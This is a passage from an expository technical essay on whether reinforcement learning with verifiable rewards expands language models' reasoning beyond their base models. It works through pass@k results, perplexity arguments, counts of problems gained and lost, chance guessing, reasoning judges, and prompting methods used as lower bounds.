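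The base model did not overtake the trained models on every benchmark. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six RLVR algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's 96.2%. The best reached 97.4%, a difference of six problems. The advantage is small, but coverage did not fall. With GRPO, the advantage disappeared as training continued.

A crossing doesn't establish the ceiling claim. If the trained model in the example above also solved five further problems that the base model could not, the base model would still lead at large k, but the claim would be false. The claim depends on which problems each model solves, which Yue and colleagues list for two benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming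 benchmark, an instruction-tuned model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the first model had missed. That one problem could be due to sampling luck, but because of it the lists support at most the claim that the problems the trained model solves are "nearly a subset" of those the original model solves, as the paper says of the AIME result.

In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues write that the gains from RLVR "rarely expand reasoning boundary". They acknowledge a very small number of problems that only the trained model solves, yet on their summary slide they describe the trained model as "bounded by its base model". One well-established exception would refute a bound but is compatible with "rarely". The slides extend the comparison to models with 72 billion parameters and include a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a reasoning model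 that was then close to the frontier. These results make it less likely that the pattern is limited to small models, but they provide little evidence about later, much more capable systems.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger R1. They found that the distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the curve of an RLVR version of the same base model did not. Because distillation is a form of post-training, this is evidence against a general ceiling on post-training at those budgets. It also shows that the method can detect an expansion when there is one, which makes the RLVR results more informative.

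### Why low perplexity is not enough

Yue and colleagues offer a second argument, which is that the trained model's solutions were already in the base model's distribution. They measure this with perplexity. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})),

where x is the problem and the sum runs over the tokens. A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave the answer's tokens a probability of about 83% each, taking the geometric mean.

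Yue and colleagues picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and from its trained version. They also collected answers from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was similar to the lower end of its perplexity on its own answers. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to produce answers like the trained model's.

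Two problems are a tiny sample, and the conclusion doesn't follow even for those two. If a 5,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.2 under the base model, the chance of sampling that exact solution is 1.2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹⁶. But any particular long answer that the base model writes is also extremely improbable, so this isn't specific to the trained model's solutions.

How often a model solves a problem depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, as with the accessible set in the last section. At a perplexity of 1.2, there are roughly 10³⁹⁶ different 5,000-token answers that are about equally likely. The model solves the problem 10% of the time if one in ten of them is correct, but only once in a billion attempts if one in a billion is correct, even though a correct answer has the same perplexity in both cases.

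Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it can also hide a single difficult step. For example, a 5,000-token proof might be routine except for one token, which begins an idea that the base model would have only once in a billion attempts. If the other tokens have a perplexity of 1.2, the unlikely token raises the perplexity of the whole proof only to 1.205. Reinforcement learning might have made that idea common, but a perplexity plot would barely show the change.

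Results from Wu and colleagues also show that perplexity tracks success only loosely. They measured a distilled starting model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 1.39 on AIME 2025 questions that the starting model could solve and its RLVR version could not, and 1.41 on Olympiad questions that only the RLVR version could solve. The averages are therefore nearly equal for questions the starting model could and could not solve, although the benchmarks differ and the groups of questions are small. RLVR training reduced the perplexity on the Olympiad questions to 1.28. For a 5,000-token solution, this small drop would multiply the probability by about 10²¹⁰.

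The perplexity result suggests that, on those two problems, the trained model wrote in a style familiar to the base model. The lists of solved problems are much better evidence of what the base model could solve.

### Counting questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compare which questions the starting model and the RLVR model each solve. They give both models the same number of attempts at each question, then sort the questions into four groups: those solved by both models, only the RLVR model, only the starting model, or neither. They call the last group "out of support", although a correct answer could still have a nonzero probability that was too low for either model to produce it within the allotted attempts.

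Their tests cover mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models in the first four rows below got 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. The 14-billion-parameter models got half as many. OLMo-2-1B got 256 attempts, on mathematics only, and the vision model OVR-7B got 8,192 attempts at visual mathematics questions.

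| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained | Only starting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
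| OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for instance, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that its starting model had solved. Its total was therefore 2,436, compared with 2,563 for the starting model.

Some of this turnover must be noise. If a model solves a question once in 2,000 attempts on average, there is a 46% chance that it will solve the question in only one of two runs of 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that questions can move between groups from one draw to the next. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Of the 223 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained or lost, we would expect about 112 losses by chance, plus or minus about 15. The actual number was 175, which is strong evidence of a real net loss. The evidence for the small differences in the 14-billion-parameter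 models is much weaker.

The same reasoning applies to the 48 gains. A question counts as gained if the trained model solves it even once, so we can't tell from the total how many of the 48 the model now solves reliably. An opponent of the ceiling claim would want to rerun the starting model on those questions with many more samples per question, and to report the trained model's success rate on each.

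Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, with 256 attempts per question at test time. On 675 olympiad questions, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gained 25 and lost 61, while supervised fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25. On Minerva, DAPO had the higher pass@1 (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning had the higher pass@256 (66.9% against 55.2%). This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding for distillation. Unlike ordinary RLVR, supervised training shows the model solutions from outside its own samples.

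Gains sometimes appeared and then vanished during a DAPO run. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved more questions than its starting model at several intermediate checkpoints, but slightly fewer by step 300. Someone who tests only the final model could therefore wrongly conclude that training never enabled it to solve more questions.

### ProRL and the distilled starting point

The two ProRL models in the table come from *ProRL: Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, which makes the opposite claim. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argue that base models match trained models at large k only in specialised domains where their earlier training was good, and that RLVR can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. Despite this disagreement, Liu and three other ProRL authors also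 worked on the study by Wu and colleagues.

ProRL trains for much longer than usual and uses several methods to keep the model exploring, including periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a more recent version of the model being trained. In the ideal case from the first section, with β = 0.2 and a reward of 0 or 1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 148. If the reference is then reset and training reaches its new optimum, the odds grow by the same factor again. Four such stages multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which would raise a success rate of one in a billion to about 33%. The support theorem holds at every stage, but the final model is very different from the original. A real run would still need to sample some correct answers first.

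Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that the model had trained on. These results are separate from the counts in the table above. On three of the tasks, the result of the comparison depends strongly on the sampling budget. "Start" is the model before ProRL training.

| Task | Start, k = 1 | Start, k = 1,024 | Start, k = 4,096 | ProRL, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 4,096 |
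|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 48.0% | 86.0% | 18.0% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 40.6% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 25.3% | 30.8% | 9.7% | 44.3% |

On graph colouring, ProRL scores 88.1% with a single attempt. The starting model falls well short of that score with 1,024 attempts but exceeds it with 4,096, so the ceiling claim holds only at the larger budget. The starting model solves all the dice problems with 8,192 attempts, but an evaluator who stopped at 1,024 would have reported that it couldn't solve half of them.

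Boxnet is the strongest evidence that training expanded capability. At 16,384 attempts, the largest budget in the study, ProRL solved 49.2% and the starting model 34.5%. The last doubling of the budget raised the starting model's score by only 1.3 points, and at that rate it would need tens of millions of attempts to match ProRL. But the starting model needs only 16 attempts to beat the 9.7% that ProRL solves in one. So boxnet counts against the ceiling claim if both models get the same large budget, but not if ProRL gets one attempt and the starting model gets at least 16.

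Part of ProRL's advantage on such tasks may come from learning the required answer format. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave answers the checker could not read, such as fractions in typesetting notation. They clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before measuring these curves, and the difference on boxnet remained. They also suggest that training made the model better at combining steps it could already do separately but rarely got right all at once.

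None of these results measures a ceiling set by pretraining, because ProRL did not start from a base model. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's output. If this model can solve a dice problem in 8,192 attempts, the skill may have come from R1 and not from pretraining. Showing that the distilled model already had ProRL's skills therefore cannot support a pretraining ceiling. The study's 48 gains do not strictly refute one either, because the original pretrained model might have been able to solve some of those questions before distillation made their solutions less likely. The results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model make this improbable for most of the questions.

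The other models in Wu and colleagues' main table had also had some post-training before RLVR. Their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues come closer to testing what pretraining supplied.

### A curriculum with a little outside help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RLVR has trouble with problems that the model never solves. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the weight

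A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the mean and all the weights are zero, so the problem contributes nothing to what the reward teaches. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets a useful signal from it only about once in 125 visits.

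Their remedy has three stages, which they repeat three times. First they sample 256 answers to each training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. Then a teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and they fine-tune the model on these solutions. Finally they apply GRPO to a range of problems chosen for their difficulty.

They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. By their count, 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem 256 times became solvable. Subtracting the remaining failures leaves 38 cases that went from solvable to unsolved, so gains outnumbered losses, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found.

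This result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can take a model past the ceiling. Every round includes solutions from a teacher, and Cai and colleagues report no comparison with a model that received only the fine-tuning. At least three of their five starting models were already instruction-tuned or distilled. Qwen2.5-7B, which is a base model, solved 15 of 50 previously unsolved problems after training. The counts also call for caution, because Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved problems for the instruction-tuned version of that model, while its benchmark scores imply about 53.

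The low scores of some starting models are another reason for doubt. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues measured DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter distilled model at 53% and 94% per attempt on the same benchmarks. A newer model of similar size is unlikely to be so much worse. Something in the test setup probably lowered its scores, such as a limit on answer length or trouble reading the answers. If so, some of the gains could come from the model adapting to that setup.

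The budget of 256 attempts per problem is also small. After 256 failures, the 95% upper limit on p is still about 1.2%, so the starting model might solve many of the "unsolved" problems once in a few hundred attempts. After the curriculum, Qwen2.5-7B solved 52.2% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, up from 40.0%. Yet Yue and colleagues, who sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem on that benchmark, found that the base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems (77%) without further training. The two groups used different setups, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the base model could probably already solve at least some of the problems that the curriculum seemed to make solvable, given four times as many attempts.

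## Lucky answers and unreliable skills

More attempts also mean more chances to be right by luck. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of hundreds or thousands of answers is correct, whatever reasoning led to it. On some benchmarks, a program that picked answers at random would score well this way.

### What a random guesser would score

Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these thousand numbers at random has a pass@k of 1 − 0.999^k. That is 12% at k = 128, 64% at k = 1,024 and over 99.9% at k = 8,192.

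Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the guesser would get 19 of the 30 right on average, as many as the RLVR model that Yue and colleagues tested. It would match or beat the base model's total of 23 about one time in ten. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, the guesser would almost certainly get all 30 right, while Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for ProRL's distilled starting model and 83.3% for ProRL.

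The models do have some skill, since they succeed in a single attempt far more often than once in a thousand. They also can't be guessing evenly, or they would have matched the guesser at 8,192 attempts. A language model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. But with this many attempts, the number of problems solved is poor evidence of skill on the hardest problems, which decide the comparison.

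Luck alone can make two pass@k curves cross. Suppose a base model and its trained version can both really solve the same 15 of 30 problems, but the trained model does so more reliably. On the other 15, the base model scatters its answers evenly over the thousand possible integer answers, while the trained model always gives the same wrong one. At k = 1,024, lucky guesses raise the base model's score to about 82%, while the trained model scores 50%.

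The ranking of models also depends on the exam year. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a base model sampled at the largest budget scored 90.0% on AIME 2024, ahead of two versions trained by reinforcement learning (83.3% and 86.7%). On AIME 2025, the base model scored 76.7%, behind the trained versions (83.3% and 90.0%). These gaps are only one to four problems. Random guessing would also reach 90% on average after about 2,300 attempts per problem.

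Random guesses are more likely to include the right answer when a question has fewer possible answers. With four options to choose from, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, and *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k study for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The study's starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% on these problems with 8,192 attempts at each.

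### How much the verifier contributes

Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier that picks out a correct answer whenever the batch contains one. To report its choice, the verifier only has to name one of k samples, which takes at most log₂(k) bits. The same limit follows from the formula for pass@k. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ kp,

so selection multiplies the success rate by at most k. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to pin down, and the verifier can supply up to log₂(k) of them.

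At k = 1,024, the verifier can supply up to 10 bits of information. An AIME answer is one of a thousand integers, so it contains only log₂(1,000), or about 9.97 bits. The verifier can therefore supply the whole answer, with the model contributing only varied guesses. But 10 bits is an upper limit, and a model that solves a problem half the time needs only one bit from the verifier.

Longer answers are harder to guess. A six-digit product contains about 20 bits, so 1,024 random guesses would solve only about one three-digit multiplication in a thousand. But a model with only part of the skill can still get full credit. If it can estimate the first three digits of the product and work out the last one, 100 candidates remain, and 1,024 guesses among them will almost certainly include the right one. Pass@k then counts the model as able to multiply, even though it guessed the other two digits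 and relied on a calculator to identify the correct guess.

### Checking the reasoning by hand

To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the problems where luck was most likely, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one correct line of reasoning on 24 of them. For the RLVR model, the figure was 23 of 25.

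To remove AIME 2024 problems that looked easy to guess, they first told Qwen2.5-7B to answer without reasoning and discarded each problem it got right only on rare occasions. This left 18 of the 30 problems. On those, the base model again overtook the trained one as k grew. Among the rarely solved problems, the base model had a valid solution to 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one to 4 of 6. On visual problems, both models had valid solutions to 7 of 8.

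These checks make it unlikely that the base models' successes were mostly luck. But the checks are small, and five out of six is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share from 36% to over 99%. The filter also discarded the problems that were easiest to guess, so the result doesn't confirm the full count of 23 out of 30.

Readers can also disagree about what counts as correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues print, as a correct example, a solution to a problem about 900 residents and the things they own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and the final answer, 73, is right. A lenient reader would accept the solution because the method is sound, but a strict one would not because of the arithmetic errors.

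### CoT-pass@k

Reading every solution by hand is impossible at scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the solutions. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer) are correct.

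Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RLVR-trained version. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge each solution three times. They report the results under three rules, which accept a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts are favourable.

The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. Training made less difference on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found valid solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attributed to that set's many physics problems and free-form answers.

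Their examples show that a badly wrong solution can still reach the right answer. One AIME 2024 problem colours each corner of an octagon red or blue at random and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to where a red one had been. The base model sorted the colourings by the number of blue corners and counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 favourable ones. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the model's final answer was right.

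A correct answer that follows faulty reasoning could be luck, or the model might have partly memorized a published answer. Memorization can't explain the lucky answers on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training cutoff. For one of those problems, the base model wrote a program that solved the wrong equations, then gave the program's output as 259, which is the correct answer.

If the task is to give a valid solution and not just a correct number, these results count against the ceiling claim at 1,024 attempts. But they come from one pair of models and two exams of 30 problems each. They are also averages, so they don't show which problems each model solved.

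It may seem odd that RLVR improves reasoning when it rewards only answers. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after valid reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and p_c the share of solutions with valid reasoning. With large groups of samples, the average weight that GRPO gives to a valid solution is

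(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive if α exceeds β, and the average weight for a flawed solution, −p_c(α − β)/σ, is then negative. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its solutions remained flawed.

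A wrong method can therefore spread through training. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) gives three contrasting cases from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, and a version trained by reinforcement learning:

- On one AIME 2026 problem, the starting model always failed. The trained model had a pass@1,024 of 100%, and the solution shown is valid.
- On one AIME 2025 problem, the starting model also always failed, and the trained model reached 84.4%. The solution shown gets the right number by wrong logic, and a random guesser would reach 64%.
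- On another AIME 2026 problem, only the starting model succeeded, 6 times in 4,096 attempts. All six solutions were wrong, and a guesser would expect about four successes.

These cases show that luck can create both false gains and false losses, but not how common each kind is, because they were chosen for the paper as illustrations.

### When the judge is wrong

A model that judges reasoning makes mistakes, and these, like lucky guesses, matter more when k is large. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions, and a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 20 of its 1,024 samples. The chance that the judge accepts at least one of the 20 is 64%.

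Requiring three favourable verdicts helps a great deal if the judge's errors are independent. The judge then accepts a flawed solution only once in 8,000 times, and the 64% falls to about 0.25%. Requiring three verdicts doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time it reads a given solution. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) describes a consistent error like this. Its judge sorted wrong answers into formatting errors and reasoning errors, and it labelled almost every response without a readable answer as a formatting error, even when the response was just one short string repeated. The researchers corrected this with fixed rules and an inspection by hand.

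Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases themselves and say that at least one of their three rules classified each one correctly. This is weaker than it sounds, because whenever the rules give different verdicts, the "any" rule accepts and the "all" rule rejects, so one of them must be right. The check shows only that they found no case in which all three rules gave the same wrong verdict.

The judge could also favour one model's style. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. In one printed example, the base model correctly finds that an expression has a maximum of 1/4, and the judge flags the missing proof that no other point gives a higher value. The criticism is fair, but a model that writes brief solutions will be marked down for this more often than one trained by RLVR to write long ones. Some of the difference in CoT-pass@k could therefore come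 from thoroughness.

### Tasks that are hard to pass by luck

Programming tasks don't need a judge, because unit tests run the submitted program on many inputs. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing, and they found the starting models' advantage at large k in their code results as well. This is good evidence that luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the tests have to be demanding, because random outputs would pass a set of only ten yes-or-no tests once in 1,024 attempts on average.

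Results on code are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported that RLVR raised pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting advantage on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. They take this as a sign that base models struggle where correct answers are hard to guess.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Another remedy is to stop counting rare successes. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then

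pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. At k = 1, the weights are equal. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.0045, so a problem that a model solves 1% of the time counts almost the same as one that it always solves.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several RLVR methods on five kinds of mathematics problem, then tested it on variants unlike those in training. The starting model solved 14.9% of the problems at τ = 0.2 but only 1.1% at τ = 0.8. GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and KL-Cov, a method that keeps the model's outputs varied, raised them to 33.6% and 23.3%. On the probability problems, the starting model was well ahead of the trained ones at large k and at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

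The threshold has to be above the rate of success by guessing. If a test has 30 possible answers, a guesser is right 3.3% of the time and passes at any lower threshold. Dragoi and colleagues point out that Cover@τ also doesn't examine the reasoning. A wrong method can therefore pass even a high threshold if it reliably gives the right answer to a particular problem. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the base model assumes that a rhombus is a square and still gets the correct answer, 480. A model that made this mistake every time would succeed on that problem 100% of the time.

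### A new skill or an old one made reliable

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* builds reliability into its definition of a skill by using two thresholds. Tasks with a success rate below about 0.023 form the null set. A model counts as capable of a task only if its success rate is at least 0.125, because it then averages at least one success in eight attempts. Tasks in between are "transitional". This gap guards against sampling noise, since a model with a success rate of 0.125 has less than a one in ten million chance of failing 128 times in a row.

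The experiment behind the definition trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, each element is a triple of letters, and combining two triples means adding their positions in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z. There are 17,576 triples, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. Training raised the success rate above the upper threshold on 22.6% of the chains that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, with success on these newly solved chains averaging about 60%. Most of the starting models were instruction-tuned, so this isn't a direct test of what pretraining supplied.

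If errors are independent, the probability of completing a task is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right, as in the earlier example of the fifty-digit numbers. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a ten-step task with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the probability becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Whether the model has gained a skill depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold.

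| Minimum success rate | Before training (0.6%) | After training (35%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Present | Present | Old skill made reliable |
| 12.5% | Absent | Present | New skill |
| 50% | Absent | Absent | No skill yet |

The published threshold mentioned in the first section typically lies between 0.001 and 0.01, and even within that range, the choice of value changes whether the model counts as having the skill. The result also depends on the task. If the task is a single step and the threshold is 50%, the model counts as having had the skill all along.

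A defender of the ceiling claim can object that a high threshold makes the claim too easy to refute. Nobody disputes that RLVR makes models more reliable, and at a threshold of 12.5%, that improvement alone can refute the claim. The objection is reasonable, but the defender can't lower the threshold indefinitely, because a model could meet a threshold below the guessing rate without any skill. On AIME, a uniform guesser is right 0.1% of the time. Checking the reasoning allows a lower threshold, provided that the checker rarely accepts a flawed solution.

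A model's steps can also become more reliable in different ways. If the right choice is already the most probable one at every step, as it would be at 60%, the model only needs to pick its most probable choice more often. If a wrong choice is the most probable one at some step, this makes the model less reliable there. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested this on MATH-500 with three pairs of models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Using the trained model's choice only where the two models' choices differed recovered 87% to 107%. On AIME 2024, taking 4.5% of the tokens from the trained model raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt success rate from 12.5% to 23.1%, the same as the trained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting a small number of decisions that the base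 model usually got wrong, rather than from greater consistency in decisions it already tended to get right.

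## Few-shot prompts, best-of-n selection and changed decoding as lower bounds

The repeated-sampling comparisons mostly kept the prompt and decoder fixed and varied the number of attempts. An evaluator can also rewrite the prompt, add a rule for choosing among answers, or change the decoder, all without changing the weights. Success with any of these methods shows that the method can elicit the skill from the base model, while failure shows only that this particular method doesn't.

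Let S(A) be the base model's score under access method A. The model's capability within budget B is the highest S(A) among all methods that fit the budget. Nobody can try every method, so the best score found so far is a lower bound on that maximum. This estimate of the ceiling can rise when someone finds a better method, but it can never fall. When a trained model reaches the required score and the base model doesn't, the base model may already have the skill and need only a better prompt to show it. A claim about the ceiling can be refuted only if it specifies which methods are allowed.

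Choosing the best of many prompts and reporting its score on the same questions can overstate the lower bound. If 500 prompts all had a true success rate of 50% on a test of 500 questions, with independent errors, the highest score would be about 57% by chance. The evaluator therefore has to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of their prompts to keep them from influencing the reasoning, although developers commonly include some when they test base models. Without examples, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This biases the comparison against them, because the trained models had learned what format to use. The bias makes the main result more convincing, since the base models still overtook the trained ones at large k. But the trained models' lead at a single attempt is probably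 due in part to a prompt that suits base models badly. Examples might have made the base models' answers less varied and so lowered their scores at large k, but an evaluator who tries both prompts can keep the better score.

### Few-shot prompts and URIAL

A few-shot prompt puts some solved problems before the question. After a list of correct products, a model that continues text is more likely to follow "347 × 286 =" with another correct product than with another exercise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) gives a clean example, because its model, GPT-3, had no post-training. On sums of two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored 34.2% without examples, 65.5% with one and 80.4% with several dozen. A few dozen solved sums can't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of others, so most of the ability to add must have been in the model. An evaluator who set *d* at 60%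 and tested only without examples would have reported that GPT-3 lacked this ability.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024), Lin and colleagues used the same method to turn base models into chat assistants. URIAL, the prompt they used for every user question, consists of a description of a helpful assistant and as few as three example questions with carefully styled answers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their developers' tuned chat versions when other language models graded the answers. Zhao and colleagues later found that URIAL still fell short of fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, especially with stronger base models. A better prompt might close that gap, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the models anything.

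Lin and colleagues also checked how the base model ranked each token in answers from a tuned Llama-2-7B. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at about 78% of positions and among its top three at about 92%. These figures suggest that tuning changes little, but a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right, as the token swaps in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* showed.

### Prompts that teach

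One objection is that a prompt may teach a skill as well as draw out an existing one. This certainly happens when the prompt contains essential information that the model couldn't have learnt elsewhere. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so a model can have learnt very little of it in pretraining. The prompts supplied a word list, example sentences and passages from a grammar book. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang on chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who had learnt from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

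In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of examples into the prompt. In one experiment they swapped the meanings of the labels in a sentiment task. With a few examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than with the ordinary labels, but with many it did almost as well. It can't have learnt the swapped labels in pretraining. These experiments show that a model can learn from its prompt, but they don't show how much a base model would learn this way, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and the models that translated Kalamang best had already had post-training.

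Learning from a prompt may well be a skill from pretraining, as defenders of the ceiling claim could argue, but relying on it changes the task. A student who can translate Kalamang with the grammar book open doesn't necessarily know Kalamang, so a definition of *T* has to state whether the book is allowed.

An evaluator can test whether few-shot examples teach a skill or only elicit it by keeping their format and making their answers wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, and scores hardly fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples therefore can't have worked mainly by teaching which label belongs to which input. If a model still multiplies well after a prompt full of wrong products, the examples taught it no arithmetic. A collapse in its score would be harder to interpret,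 because the model may be imitating the errors. Correct additions in the same layout would be a useful further test, since they show the format without demonstrating multiplication or giving wrong answers.

Another control removes one part of the prompt at a time. Aycock and colleagues did this with the Kalamang book and found that almost all the benefit came from its translated example sentences and very little from its grammar explanations. An evaluator can also give the same prompt to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, both models are probably learning the skill from the prompt.

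### Two opening tokens

Some effective prompts are too short to give the model much new information. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. Without using reference answers, they found 20 likely openings from 30 training problems and kept the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most often.

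For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised it from 72% to 87%, about the same as the trained version. Choosing one of 20 openings supplies less than five bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning also increased the probability of Olmo's opening, from 0.14 to 0.65.

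The opening also lengthened Olmo's average answer from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the "Okay" ones and scored worse than using no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, "Okay" kept its advantage at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward.

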